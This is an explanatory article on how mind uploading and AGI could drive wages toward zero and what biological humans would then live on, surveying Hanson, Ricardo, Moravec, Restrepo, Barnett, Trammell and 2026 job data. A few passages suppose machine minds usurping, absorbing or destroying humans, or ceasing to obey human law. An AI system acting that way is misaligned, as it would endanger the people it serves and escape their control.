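# Mind uploading, advanced AI and the long-run future of biological humans

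## Uploads, AI and the question of what happens to people

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for copying a person into a computer by scanning the brain in fine detail, building a software model of it, and running the model so that it behaves as the person would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. Artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers build without copying any particular person, is the other way to get machines that think as well as people do. Most adults depend on being paid for their work, and either technology could end that. If machines can do all work more cheaply than biological humans (people with ordinary human bodies and brains), what will those humans live on, who will decide how much they get, and will they survive?

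### Two kinds of machine mind

An upload is a software model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Whole brain emulation is the engineering project of scanning a brain and running a working model of it. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), who later called uploads "ems", compared making an upload to "porting" a program, that is, moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it does its job, as long as she knows the language of the original well enough to reproduce each instruction on the new machine.

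The brain's counterpart to the language is the behaviour of its small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells). Researchers would first need a good enough model of how each kind of part changes in response to its neighbours. Then they would take one brain apart and record every part, its current state and its connections. If they link the small models in the same pattern, the whole should respond to input much as the original brain did, even though nobody can explain how that brain drafts a contract or understands a joke. Hanson contrasted this with AI, which he likened to rewriting the program from scratch.

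Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work humans can do. Many people use the term more loosely, including the business professor Ethan Mollick, who requires only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that test. The difference between the definitions matters for wages, since an AI could pass Mollick's test and still leave plumbers and nurses with plenty to do. Full automation describes a whole economy in which machines can do every paid task, whether or not some people still work. Neither term implies that machines cost less than people, and a machine that can do a clerk's job for $1,000 an hour would not replace the clerk.

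Earlier machines did a few tasks each and left the rest to people. An upload or an AGI could move into whatever job the displaced worker tries next. Another of its advantages over earlier machines is that its training can be copied. Once an upload has trained as a contract lawyer, its owner or the upload itself can write the same brain state into a second computer, and the second lawyer starts work that day. A human lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. As Hanson pointed out, the number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories can make the hardware and someone can pay for it. The same is true of AI, which is software from the start.

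Uploads could also think faster than people, because a faster computer runs the same mind faster. Hanson worked through an example using a type of computer that existed only as a design. If a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second to run at normal human speed, an upload in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than a person while using about 16 watts, compared with roughly 100 watts for a human body. Since the hardware is speculative, the example gives little idea of what the first uploads would cost. Hanson also expected that great speed might not be worth the expense while most of an upload's co-workers were still human.

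The low power figure points to upkeep, which may be the most important difference for wages. A subsistence wage, the lowest on which a worker can stay alive, has to cover food, shelter and warmth for a biological human, and hardware and power for an upload. Computers have long been getting cheaper relative to food and shelter, so an upload willing to work for little more than its upkeep might eventually undercut any human. An AI earns no wage, but its owner can charge as little for its work as the AI costs to run.

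### Wage, income and security

Cheap machine labour threatens a person's wage, but whether it threatens their livelihood depends on what other income there is. A household could lose all its wages and still support itself if its other income were large enough.

Take a couple with two jobs that bring in $70,000 a year between them. They own $100,000 in shares, which pay 4 per cent, and they get $2,000 in child benefit. The shares are capital, a word that covers anything people own that yields income, such as land, factories and computers. The $4,000 from the shares is capital income, and the child benefit is a public payment. So the household's yearly income is

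income = *wh* + *rK* + *T*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *h* the hours worked, *r* the rate of return, *K* the value of the capital and *T* the public payments. Wages make up 92 per cent of this couple's $76,000. The same fraction worked out for a whole economy is the labour share: the part of all income that employers pay as wages.

Now suppose that a machine can do either job for $1 an hour. No employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. The couple's 4,000 hours a year would earn them $4,000, far too little to live on, and the wage falls towards zero as the machine gets cheaper. Their income then depends entirely on the other two terms. Suppose the machine economy has grown so much that their shares are worth $1 million and pay 6 per cent, and the government has begun to pay each adult $15,000 a year. Their neighbours had the same jobs but own no shares, and live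 under a government that has added no new payment.

| Yearly income | The couple today | The couple, after wages vanish | The neighbours, after wages vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Capital income | $4,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Public payments | $2,000 | $32,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $76,000 | $92,000 | $2,000 |

The numbers are invented, but a standard model of economic growth also produces the split between wages and income. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts human and machine workers into one pool of labour, so whether the machines are uploads or AI makes no difference to wages in the model. Once machine workers are cheap enough to be worth building, wages fall with the price of computers, possibly below human subsistence, yet average income per human can rise rapidly. The rise in income depends on the assumption that humans as a group keep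 a constant fraction of all capital. Because it is an average, many families could still end up in the neighbours' position.

The table leaves out a third thing, which is a person's security from being dispossessed or killed. The couple will receive their $92,000 only as long as courts uphold their title to the shares and a government keeps sending the payments. If either stops, they have no job to fall back on and no labour to withhold in protest. People discussing the future of work often switch from one of these three things to another, so that showing total wealth will rise seems to show that people will be safe, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

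### A short history of the question

The English economist David Ricardo believed for most of his career that labour-saving machinery was good for everybody. He thought workers who lost one job would find another, because the capital that had employed them still existed and its owner would want to use it. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his main book, saying he had been wrong about the workers, though not about landlords and capitalists.

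In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo describes an employer with £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 each year on wages. His men produce goods worth £15,000, which gives him back his £13,000 and a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000. But this leaves only £5,500 for the following year's wages, so demand for his workers' labour falls by more than half even though his own income has not fallen.

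Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions came gradually, that owners would save part of their gains and hire again, and that capital would go abroad if a country held machinery back. It would still be better to have the machines at home, he argued, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That was true of every machine he could have known, but it would not be true under full automation, and much of his reassurance would no longer hold. He came closer to the modern problem in a passage about a farmer who finds that he would get a better return by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty of his hundred men.

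For a century and a half, most of the evidence supported Ricardo's earlier opinion, as new machines seemed to raise the demand for skilled workers. Hanson notes that a few well-known economists, including John Maynard Keynes, nevertheless expected machines to replace most human labour eventually. He also gives the example of horses, which became more useful with carriages but were later replaced by cars.

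Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, considered consequences beyond wages. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He was cheerful about this prospect but did not want to miss the fun, and he saw uploading as a remedy for being overtaken by AI. In an article drawn from the book (Moravec, 1989, in *After Life*), he imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, so that the patient could join the machines as an equal.

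Moravec turned to the economics in *The Age of Robots* (1993), six years before his second book on the subject, *Robot* (1999). He argued that robots would take over so much work that wages could no longer support most people, while anyone who owned shares in the robot companies would go on collecting dividends. The majority without shares would not accept this, and would vote to tax the companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race", and compared it to the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers already did the kind of work he expected robots to do.

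Moravec was less reassuring about security, perhaps unintentionally. He thought humans would be safe on Earth because only they could vote and they would build obedience to the law into the companies' software. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet. There would be no such laws in space, where Moravec expected stronger minds to absorb weaker ones, including humans who left Earth too late. His retired humans would therefore have a high income without wages, but their survival would depend on much more intelligent beings continuing to obey human rules.

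In 1994, Hanson changed the order of events, suggesting that uploads might come before AI because intelligence may be too hard to understand for anyone to write an AI before brains can be copied. Uploads would then cause the upheaval. Their numbers would explode and wages would fall for both humans and uploads, while total wealth grew. He advised readers to put their savings into a wide range of assets, and added in a footnote that the same advice would hold if AI came first. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) again put uploads first. He expected cheap uploads "within perhaps a century" and assumed that other kinds of AI would then be less than halfway to human ability.

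By that time public discussion was mostly about robots and AI. Without mentioning uploads, the physicist Stephen Hawking told an online audience in 2015 that machines could give everyone a life of leisure, but that "most people can end up miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully opposed sharing the wealth (reported in Common Dreams, 2015).

Developments since then have weakened the case for uploads coming first. Hanson argued that writing an AI requires understanding intelligence, while copying a brain does not. But AI developers now train a large network on huge amounts of text and practice problems, using a program that adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well, and they only partly understand the result. Porting is therefore no longer the only approach that avoids the need to understand intelligence.

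In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models did the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI to the standard the group expects of an employee.

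### The positions

Much of the disagreement about what happens next comes from two factual questions: whether uploads could still arrive before AGI, and whether people whose work nobody needs can keep their property and continue to receive payments. The main positions are these.

- Human work will go on paying enough to live on, because some tasks will remain that machines do less well or that customers want from a human being.
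- Wages may disappear, but people who own capital can live on what the machines earn.
- Governments can tax the machine economy and pay everybody an income.
- People should become uploads, and so have the machines' advantages for themselves.
- AI would displace or destroy biological humans and uploads alike.
- The replacement of humanity by machine minds could be a good outcome, depending on what those minds are like.
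- Societies should stop the change, or at least keep a secure place for people who want to stay as they are.

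## Whether human work would still pay enough to live on

The history of wages supports the view that human work will still pay enough to live on. Average wages have risen enormously in the two centuries since David Ricardo concluded that machinery could harm workers. When tractors replaced farm hands, food became cheaper, families spent the savings on other things, and the businesses selling those things hired more people. Machines also helped the remaining workers produce more, so employers could afford to pay them more.

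Human work may not pay enough to live on if full automation leaves people no other tasks to move to. But optimists argue that even if machines could do everything, people would keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, and some customers would insist on a human.

### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other work by doing it than anyone else would. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 10 contracts or cook 20 meals, while a person can draft 1 contract or cook 10 meals. For each meal cooked, the machine gives up half a contract and the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the machine spends an hour drafting instead of cooking, it produces 10 more contracts and 20 fewer meals. The person can cook those 20 meals in two hours by giving up 2 contracts, which leaves a gain of 8 contracts. So there is a gain from employing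 the person even though the machine is better at both tasks.

The machine's rental price limits what the cook can earn, whatever the size of the gain. A customer who wants ten meals can hire her for an hour or rent the machine for half an hour, so she can charge at most half the machine's hourly price. If the machine costs $60 an hour, she earns up to $30. If it costs $1, she earns up to 50 cents. Even at that lower price, cooking is still her best option, because drafting a contract would bring in 10 cents.

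Whether she can live on 50 cents an hour depends on how other prices have changed. The cooking in a meal now costs only 5 cents, but the ingredients and her rent may not have become cheaper. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy enough food to survive. He added that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so it is not very reassuring that jobs would still exist.

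### When machines join the labour force

The price of machine time depends on how many machines people build. In his 2001 growth model, Hanson wrote the economy's output as

*Y* = *A L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

where *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is the single pool of workers mentioned earlier,

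*L* = *H* + *U*

with *H* for the humans and *U* for the machines that can replace them in any job.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. While machine workers cost too much to be worth building, *U* is zero and the wage is α*Y*/*H*, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper ordinary computers raise output and therefore wages, as they have so far.

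Eventually computers become so cheap that a machine worker would earn back the cost of building it. Investors then build machine workers until wages have fallen so far that one more would only just pay for itself. After that, wages fall with the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, which would take a wage of $40,000 down to $1,250 in ten years. Copying uploads would push wages down in the same way.

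Meanwhile the economy grows much faster, since factories can now produce its workforce. The growth rate in the model is

*g* = (*a* + α*n* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the rate of general technical progress (1 per cent a year), *n* is human population growth (1.5 per cent) and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously). Hanson set β at 0.5. When machines take over human jobs, labour's weight in the formula moves from α, where it multiplies slow population growth, to γ, where it multiplies the rapid fall in computer prices.

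| Who does the work | α | γ | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with ordinary computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, except for a few human-only jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Hanson called these values conservative, but the results are very sensitive to the model's assumptions. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. He also cited a projection from past growth, with large uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. That has not happened. The mechanism is more believable than the dates and growth rates, but it lowers wages only if each additional worker adds less output than the last. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns partly to stop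 growth in his model from accelerating without limit.

### The value of the compute saved

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes a different assumption and gets a much less gloomy result. He treats AGI as a way to turn compute (computing capacity) into any kind of work. The supply of compute is limited, so using it for one task means not using it for another.

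A person's work is then worth the compute it saves. An employer will pay a bookkeeper up to the rent of the computers that could do her job, because hiring her frees them for something else. If she could do several jobs, she should choose the one that would take the most compute to automate.

Restrepo also explains why machines would do some of the work in every essential job, although comparative advantage might seem to leave some of those jobs to people. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising indefinitely. Growing food, producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. If people did all the deliveries while machines did everything else, machine output would grow but the number of deliveries would not. Some extra compute would soon be worth more in delivery than anywhere else, so its owners would move it there.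 This is consistent with comparative advantage. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

Once compute does all the bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to total compute, with people counted as extra computers. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Since compute can now replace every other input, each additional computer adds as much output as the one before. The price of compute therefore settles at a constant level instead of falling as in Hanson's model, and so do wages.

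The labour share still goes to zero, because the number of computers keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10^25 operations per second. Their share of the total falls to 1 per cent once machine compute reaches about 8 × 10^27:

8 × 10^25 / (8 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^27) ≈ 0.01

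Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second, a figure that goes back to a 2023 estimate. That capacity would have to double about 23 times to reach 8 × 10^27, the level at which people's share would fall to 1 per cent. But the brain's speed is only a stand-in for how much compute a machine needs to do the job. If good software needed a thousandth as many operations as the brain, people's share would fall to 1 per cent at about 8 × 10^24.

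Even if wages shrink towards zero as a share of income, they need not be small in dollars, because total income is growing. Restrepo proves that total wages can never be lower than they were before AGI, using a thought experiment about a "no-AGI zone". Imagine moving 1,000 workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, into a zone where everyone works as they did before AGI. Suppose they used to earn $50 million a year between them. With constant returns to scale, they can produce $50 million again, because the zone is a smaller copy of the old economy. Now suppose that AGI had cut their earnings to $40 million before the move. In a competitive market, wages equal what workers add to output, so the rest of the economy would lose $40 million when they left, and total output would rise by $10 million. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can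 raise output, so the workers must have been earning at least $50 million.

The proof covers total wages. An individual can do much worse, especially someone whose skill has been scarce. If AI can do every bottleneck task except one, the people who do that task may earn a large premium, which they lose once AI can do that task too. Restrepo expects sudden falls of this kind if software limits automation, and a gradual change with rising total wages if a shortage of compute limits it.

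Restrepo's proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources that limit output. But the zone's workers need land to live on and grow food. If the AGI economy wants the same land and energy, the workers have to outbid it, and they may no longer be able to afford their old way of life. He accepts that the logic "breaks down" here but thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

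### Land and the limits of innovation

Barnett starts from the resource that Restrepo's proof leaves out. Suppose that output is

*Y* = *A L*^0.6 *K*^0.3 *W*^0.1

where *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling everything would double output, but nobody can double the land. The wage is again the marginal product of labour:

wage = 0.6 *A L*^−0.4 *K*^0.3 *W*^0.1

Now suppose AGI multiplies both labour and capital by 100 while land stays the same. The wage is multiplied by 100^−0.4 × 100^0.3 = 100^−0.1, or about 0.63, a fall of 37 per cent, while output becomes 63 times as large. To keep the wage where it was, technology (*A*) has to improve by about 58 per cent.

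Wages fall much further if ordinary capital grows more slowly than labour. Barnett thinks this could happen early on, because the supply of computer chips doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. If labour grows a hundredfold and capital does not grow at all, the wage falls by 84 per cent, and technology would have to improve more than sixfold to make up for it.

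AGI would also speed up research, and the 58 per cent required is modest. Barnett agrees that innovation could keep wages up for many years, even after AGI is widely used, but doubts that it could do so for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point there will be little left to invent, and after that each additional machine worker makes land scarcer relative to labour, which lowers wages.

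Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what people needed to live on, some people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Machine workers would remove this floor on wages, since they can keep working at any wage that covers their energy. They would also compete with people for land, because a field can be used for a data centre instead of wheat. A person might then be unable to earn enough to buy the food they need.

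Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds come from his judgement of how soon land and capital will start to matter more than innovation, not from his equations. He allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people and a period when nobody trusts AI to manage things. The odds apply only to wages. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, public payments or charity, although he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

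Restrepo and Barnett disagree little about the logic. Restrepo says that his proof fails if other scarce resources limit production, and Barnett says that wages can keep rising while innovation outpaces scarcity. They differ on how much land and energy AGI could add, and on whether to judge the outcome over the coming decades or at the physical limits of technology. Barnett's argument seems stronger for the very long run. For the next few decades, it depends heavily on how fast capital can grow, because scarcity of land alone lowers wages slowly in the example above. With an exponent of 0.1, labour and capital have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages by nine tenths.

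Restrepo also argues in a footnote that even if land is fixed, the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a group, but it does not help a tenant, who owns labour but no land.

### Tasks that machines never reach

The argument so far assumes that machines can eventually do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens if they can't. They break human work down into very small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs for each. As computers improve, a frontier moves up the ranking, and machines can do every task below it.

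The outcome then depends on whether there is a limit to how complex a task people can do. A human brain has finite capacity, so there may be one. In that case, automation eventually passes it and wages collapse. If there is no limit, some work always remains. Wages then depend on whether automation crowds people into fewer tasks faster than the growth of capital makes those tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

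| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines reach the last task |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

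Wages can collapse before every task is automated, because people who lose one task look for work in the others. Once enough tasks are automated, the rest can't employ everyone, and some people have to compete directly with machines.

The first scenario is the hopeful one, but its wage gains do not last if a resource such as land or minerals is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh assumed that a tenth of output went to such a resource, wages peaked after about ten years and labour had lost its scarcity value after 25, although machines never ran out of tasks to take over. In another version, machines also do research, and rapid technical progress lifts wages again. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not model them together, so their work does not settle the disagreement between Restrepo and Barnett.

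### Customers who want a human

Humans may also keep doing a task because people prefer it that way. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Hanson suggested that being served by a real person may carry status. If customers always spend the same fraction of their income on services that only humans can provide, wages rise as fast as output per person, even when machines do everything else.

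The second row of Hanson's growth table is an example. If labour's weight fell from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight, wages would drop to a fifth of their previous level. With output doubling every 27 months, they would recover in about five and a half years and then keep rising.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is beyond machines. He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He thinks that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so a preference for humans makes them more expensive to replace, but not infinitely so. On that view, hospitality and live performance could remain human jobs indefinitely, but the people doing them could never earn more than it would cost to replace them.

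Restrepo's argument applies to customers who want to feel better and have found that people are good at helping them, but not to those for whom it matters that a priest is human. Compute can't supply a human priest, and the price of one's services can rise with the customer's income. Korinek and Suh doubt that even these jobs are entirely safe. Leaving court cases to human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and a robot priest might imitate a person, flaws included, so well that nobody could tell.

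No one knows how much people in a very rich economy would spend on human service. Hanson's 5 per cent is an illustration, and the other authors argue from examples. Even a small fraction could support good wages if total income grew enough and customers spread the money over many workers, not just a few famous performers.

### Why theory leaves the answer open

In almost every economic model, full automation greatly increases output and greatly reduces the labour share. Wages are the product of the two. If output grows a hundredfold and the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, wages rise by two thirds. If the share falls to 0.1 per cent instead, wages drop to a sixth of what they were. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) shows that we can't determine from theory alone which of these to expect.

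He sorts the possibilities by returns to scale, which is how output changes when labour and capital both double, and by how well machines replace people. Machines may be perfect substitutes for people, or people may still add a little when they work with machines.

| If labour and capital both double, output | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
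| less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Hanson's and Barnett's results belong in the top right-hand cell. Many people reach the same conclusion by asking why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that if a kilowatt-hour could do a day's skilled work, it would not stay cheap, because power companies could charge a lot for it. The worry is sound only if the whole economy becomes crowded, for instance because each new robot leaves less land and fewer minerals for everyone else.

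Restrepo's assumptions belong in the cell below, where Trammell finds that wages could go either way. Their results differ because Restrepo's pre-AGI economy runs on labour alone, so his workers can always go back to it, while workers in Trammell's example also need equipment. Investors can put the same capital into equipment or into robots. If robots take a lot of capital to build, they stay relatively few, and most of the extra wealth goes into equipment that makes people more productive. If robots take little capital to build, they compete with people for the equipment, and wages fall. Capital is therefore another scarce resource that a no-AGI zone might be unable to afford.

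The outcome in the middle cell on the left is less secure than the table suggests, because the table treats all capital as alike. Suppose some firms use only machines while others combine machines with people. If the machine-only firms' technology improves much faster, investors will move their money there and leave human workers with fewer and fewer tools. Wages can then fall towards zero, even if returns to scale are constant and workers still add something to the machines.

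Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh for trying to calculate the level at which wages would stagnate. They started with an equation that fits today's economy and made machines gradually more interchangeable with people, while holding another number in the equation fixed. Holding a different combination of numbers fixed would have been just as reasonable and could have given an arbitrarily different wage. Trammell says Korinek agreed with him in conversation. This criticism is a good reason not to trust any figure for wages under full automation, but it does not affect the point that wages stop rising with output once people are perfectly replaceable.

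Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and Trammell agreed. Trammell took no position on how likely those conditions are, but said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett on balance because investors could move capital away from human workers. He also thinks constant returns are a fair approximation for now, since natural resources earn only a small part of today's income.

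### Jobs and pay in 2026

The models are little help in interpreting today's labour market, because in most of the scenarios where wages eventually collapse, they hold up or rise at first. A good jobs report is therefore no evidence against Barnett. Labour market data can still show whether AI has begun to replace people in particular jobs.

The most detailed figures come from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no general loss of jobs to AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had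 kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Kaymak (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, likewise reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find a job, not because they lose jobs faster. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), only about 3 per cent said AI had cost them a job. The figure may be so low because people who were never hired have no lost job to report.

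AI may not be the cause. Job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and some researchers cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they allow for interest rates and leave out technology firms, and it has kept widening since rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

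In one of those surveys, however, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. Their paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also reports no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The results were the same when they counted people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job.

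The American economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, according to a report covered by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall, according to the report.

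Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that AI has mainly affected the number of jobs and not base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. This is roughly what one would expect while people can still move to work that machines do badly. A young programmer who can't find a job today can train as a nurse, and her wage will not depend on the cost of running a coding program.

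## Living on investments while uploads do the work

In the world Hanson describes in his 1994 essay and *The Age of Em*, uploads arrive before AGI and do nearly all the work for very low pay. Biological humans who own shares, land or patents stop working and get richer.

### How copying sets the wage

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would have her skills and memories but otherwise start from scratch. She has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. It would if its wage, plus interest on any savings it started with, paid for some minimum standard of living.

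The copy may not need savings. As long as lawyers earn well above that minimum, an investor can lend it the price of its computer and body and collect repayments from its wages. Suppose power and upkeep cost $1,000 a year, repayments are $2,000, and the lawyer thinks a life worth living takes another $3,000 for comforts and time off. She will agree to be copied at any wage above $6,000. If lawyers earn $100,000, she agrees, and her copies, who think as she does, agree to more copies. Copying continues until the added lawyers bring the wage down to $6,000. Another upload who needs only $1,000 for comforts will keep agreeing to copies until the wage falls to $4,000.

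The least demanding uploads therefore set the wage. Even if most uploads refuse to make copies, a few willing ones are enough, as long as they can't agree among themselves to hold wages up. Many of the original lawyers will lose their jobs even though there will be more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of those working will be copies of one person.

Trades in which no upload has trained are only a little safer. If the pay is good enough, an investor will lend a copy the money to learn the trade. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson listed what would make up an upload's pay:

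wage = *h* + *C*/*N* + *e*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *C* is the cost of training one upload for the job, *N* is the number of copies made after training, and *e* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. If training costs $500,000 and the trained upload makes 100,000 copies, each copy has to recover only $5. Scarce skill, which makes human lawyers expensive, would add almost nothing to the price of an upload. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs.

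Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. Creative work might suffer if a million copies all had the same ideas, but he thought a large family of identical workers could have an advantage in contract law, because clients would know exactly what they were getting.

### Why a human could not match the price

The 7-millimetre upload in Hanson's 1994 essay shows how low the running cost might go. At 260 times human speed and 16 watts, a year of its experience takes about a day and a half by the calendar and uses roughly half a kilowatt-hour:

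16 watts × 8,766 hours / 260 ≈ 540 watt-hours

At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a year of an uploaded lawyer's life would cost 8 cents, whereas a human lawyer needs a year's food to do a year's work.

These figures are based on a nanomechanical computer designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, which would calculate with moving parts about the size of molecules. But the conclusion would hold for much less efficient hardware, since a machine that used 10,000 times as much power would still use only about $800 of electricity a year. The computer itself would cost extra, and the essay gives no price for it.

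### Selection for people who accept hard lives

As wages fall, more uploads would decide that another copy is not worth making. Those who keep copying themselves would be capable people who, in Hanson's words, "value life even when life is hard". Their copies would share their values, because copying a mind passes on its character far more reliably than raising a child does. Investors would speed up this selection by looking for the people with the most extreme and adaptable values, who are the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson concluded that natural selection, which has been too slow to keep up with recent changes in human life, would again strongly influence what people value.

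He expected that, over many rounds of copying, the upload families that grew would be those that got the best long-term return on their money, including money spent on new skills and on leisure. They would give up comforts that did not make them more productive, but selection would not make uploads as poor as possible. A family that made copies just for pleasure would soon be large, but it would earn poor returns and eventually fall behind.

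Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose an upload could send a copy into a risky business that would probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its computer. Some people would refuse because they see this as death. Others might think it no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the only loss is what the copy experienced after the split. Hanson expected the second attitude to become dominant.

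In the book, uploads work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, and most of them are copies of about 1,000 unusually productive people. They have little money left after paying for hardware, but they spend their free time in beautiful virtual places and don't have to suffer hunger or disease.

### How owners could get rich

Each upload adds to output, so total wealth rises even as pay per worker falls. Uploads spend much of their earnings on hardware rent, electricity and loan repayments, and this money goes to the humans who own the computers, power stations and loans. Hanson expects wages' share of world income to rise, whereas in most models of full automation it falls towards zero. The rise does not help human workers, because the wages go to uploads.

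In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that most humans would gain only if they held roughly the same mix of assets as each other, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if a large part of upload wages went to repaying those firms. Lenders might enforce repayment by refusing to deal with any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to a whole family of copies at once. If all this worked, Hanson wrote, his readers could stop working "yet get richer and richer."

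A small holding could provide a substantial income if output doubled every 18 months, as it does with an all-machine workforce in Hanson's 2001 model. If a household's share of the economy paid $500 a year at first, the same share would pay about $50,000 a year after ten years, when output had doubled almost seven times, but a household that started with no holdings would still have no investment income.

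Even the first household has to support itself through the ten years. If its wages disappear at the start and it needs $15,000 a year, it will wait more than seven years for its shares to pay that much, and if it sells them to buy food in the meantime, it will miss the boom.

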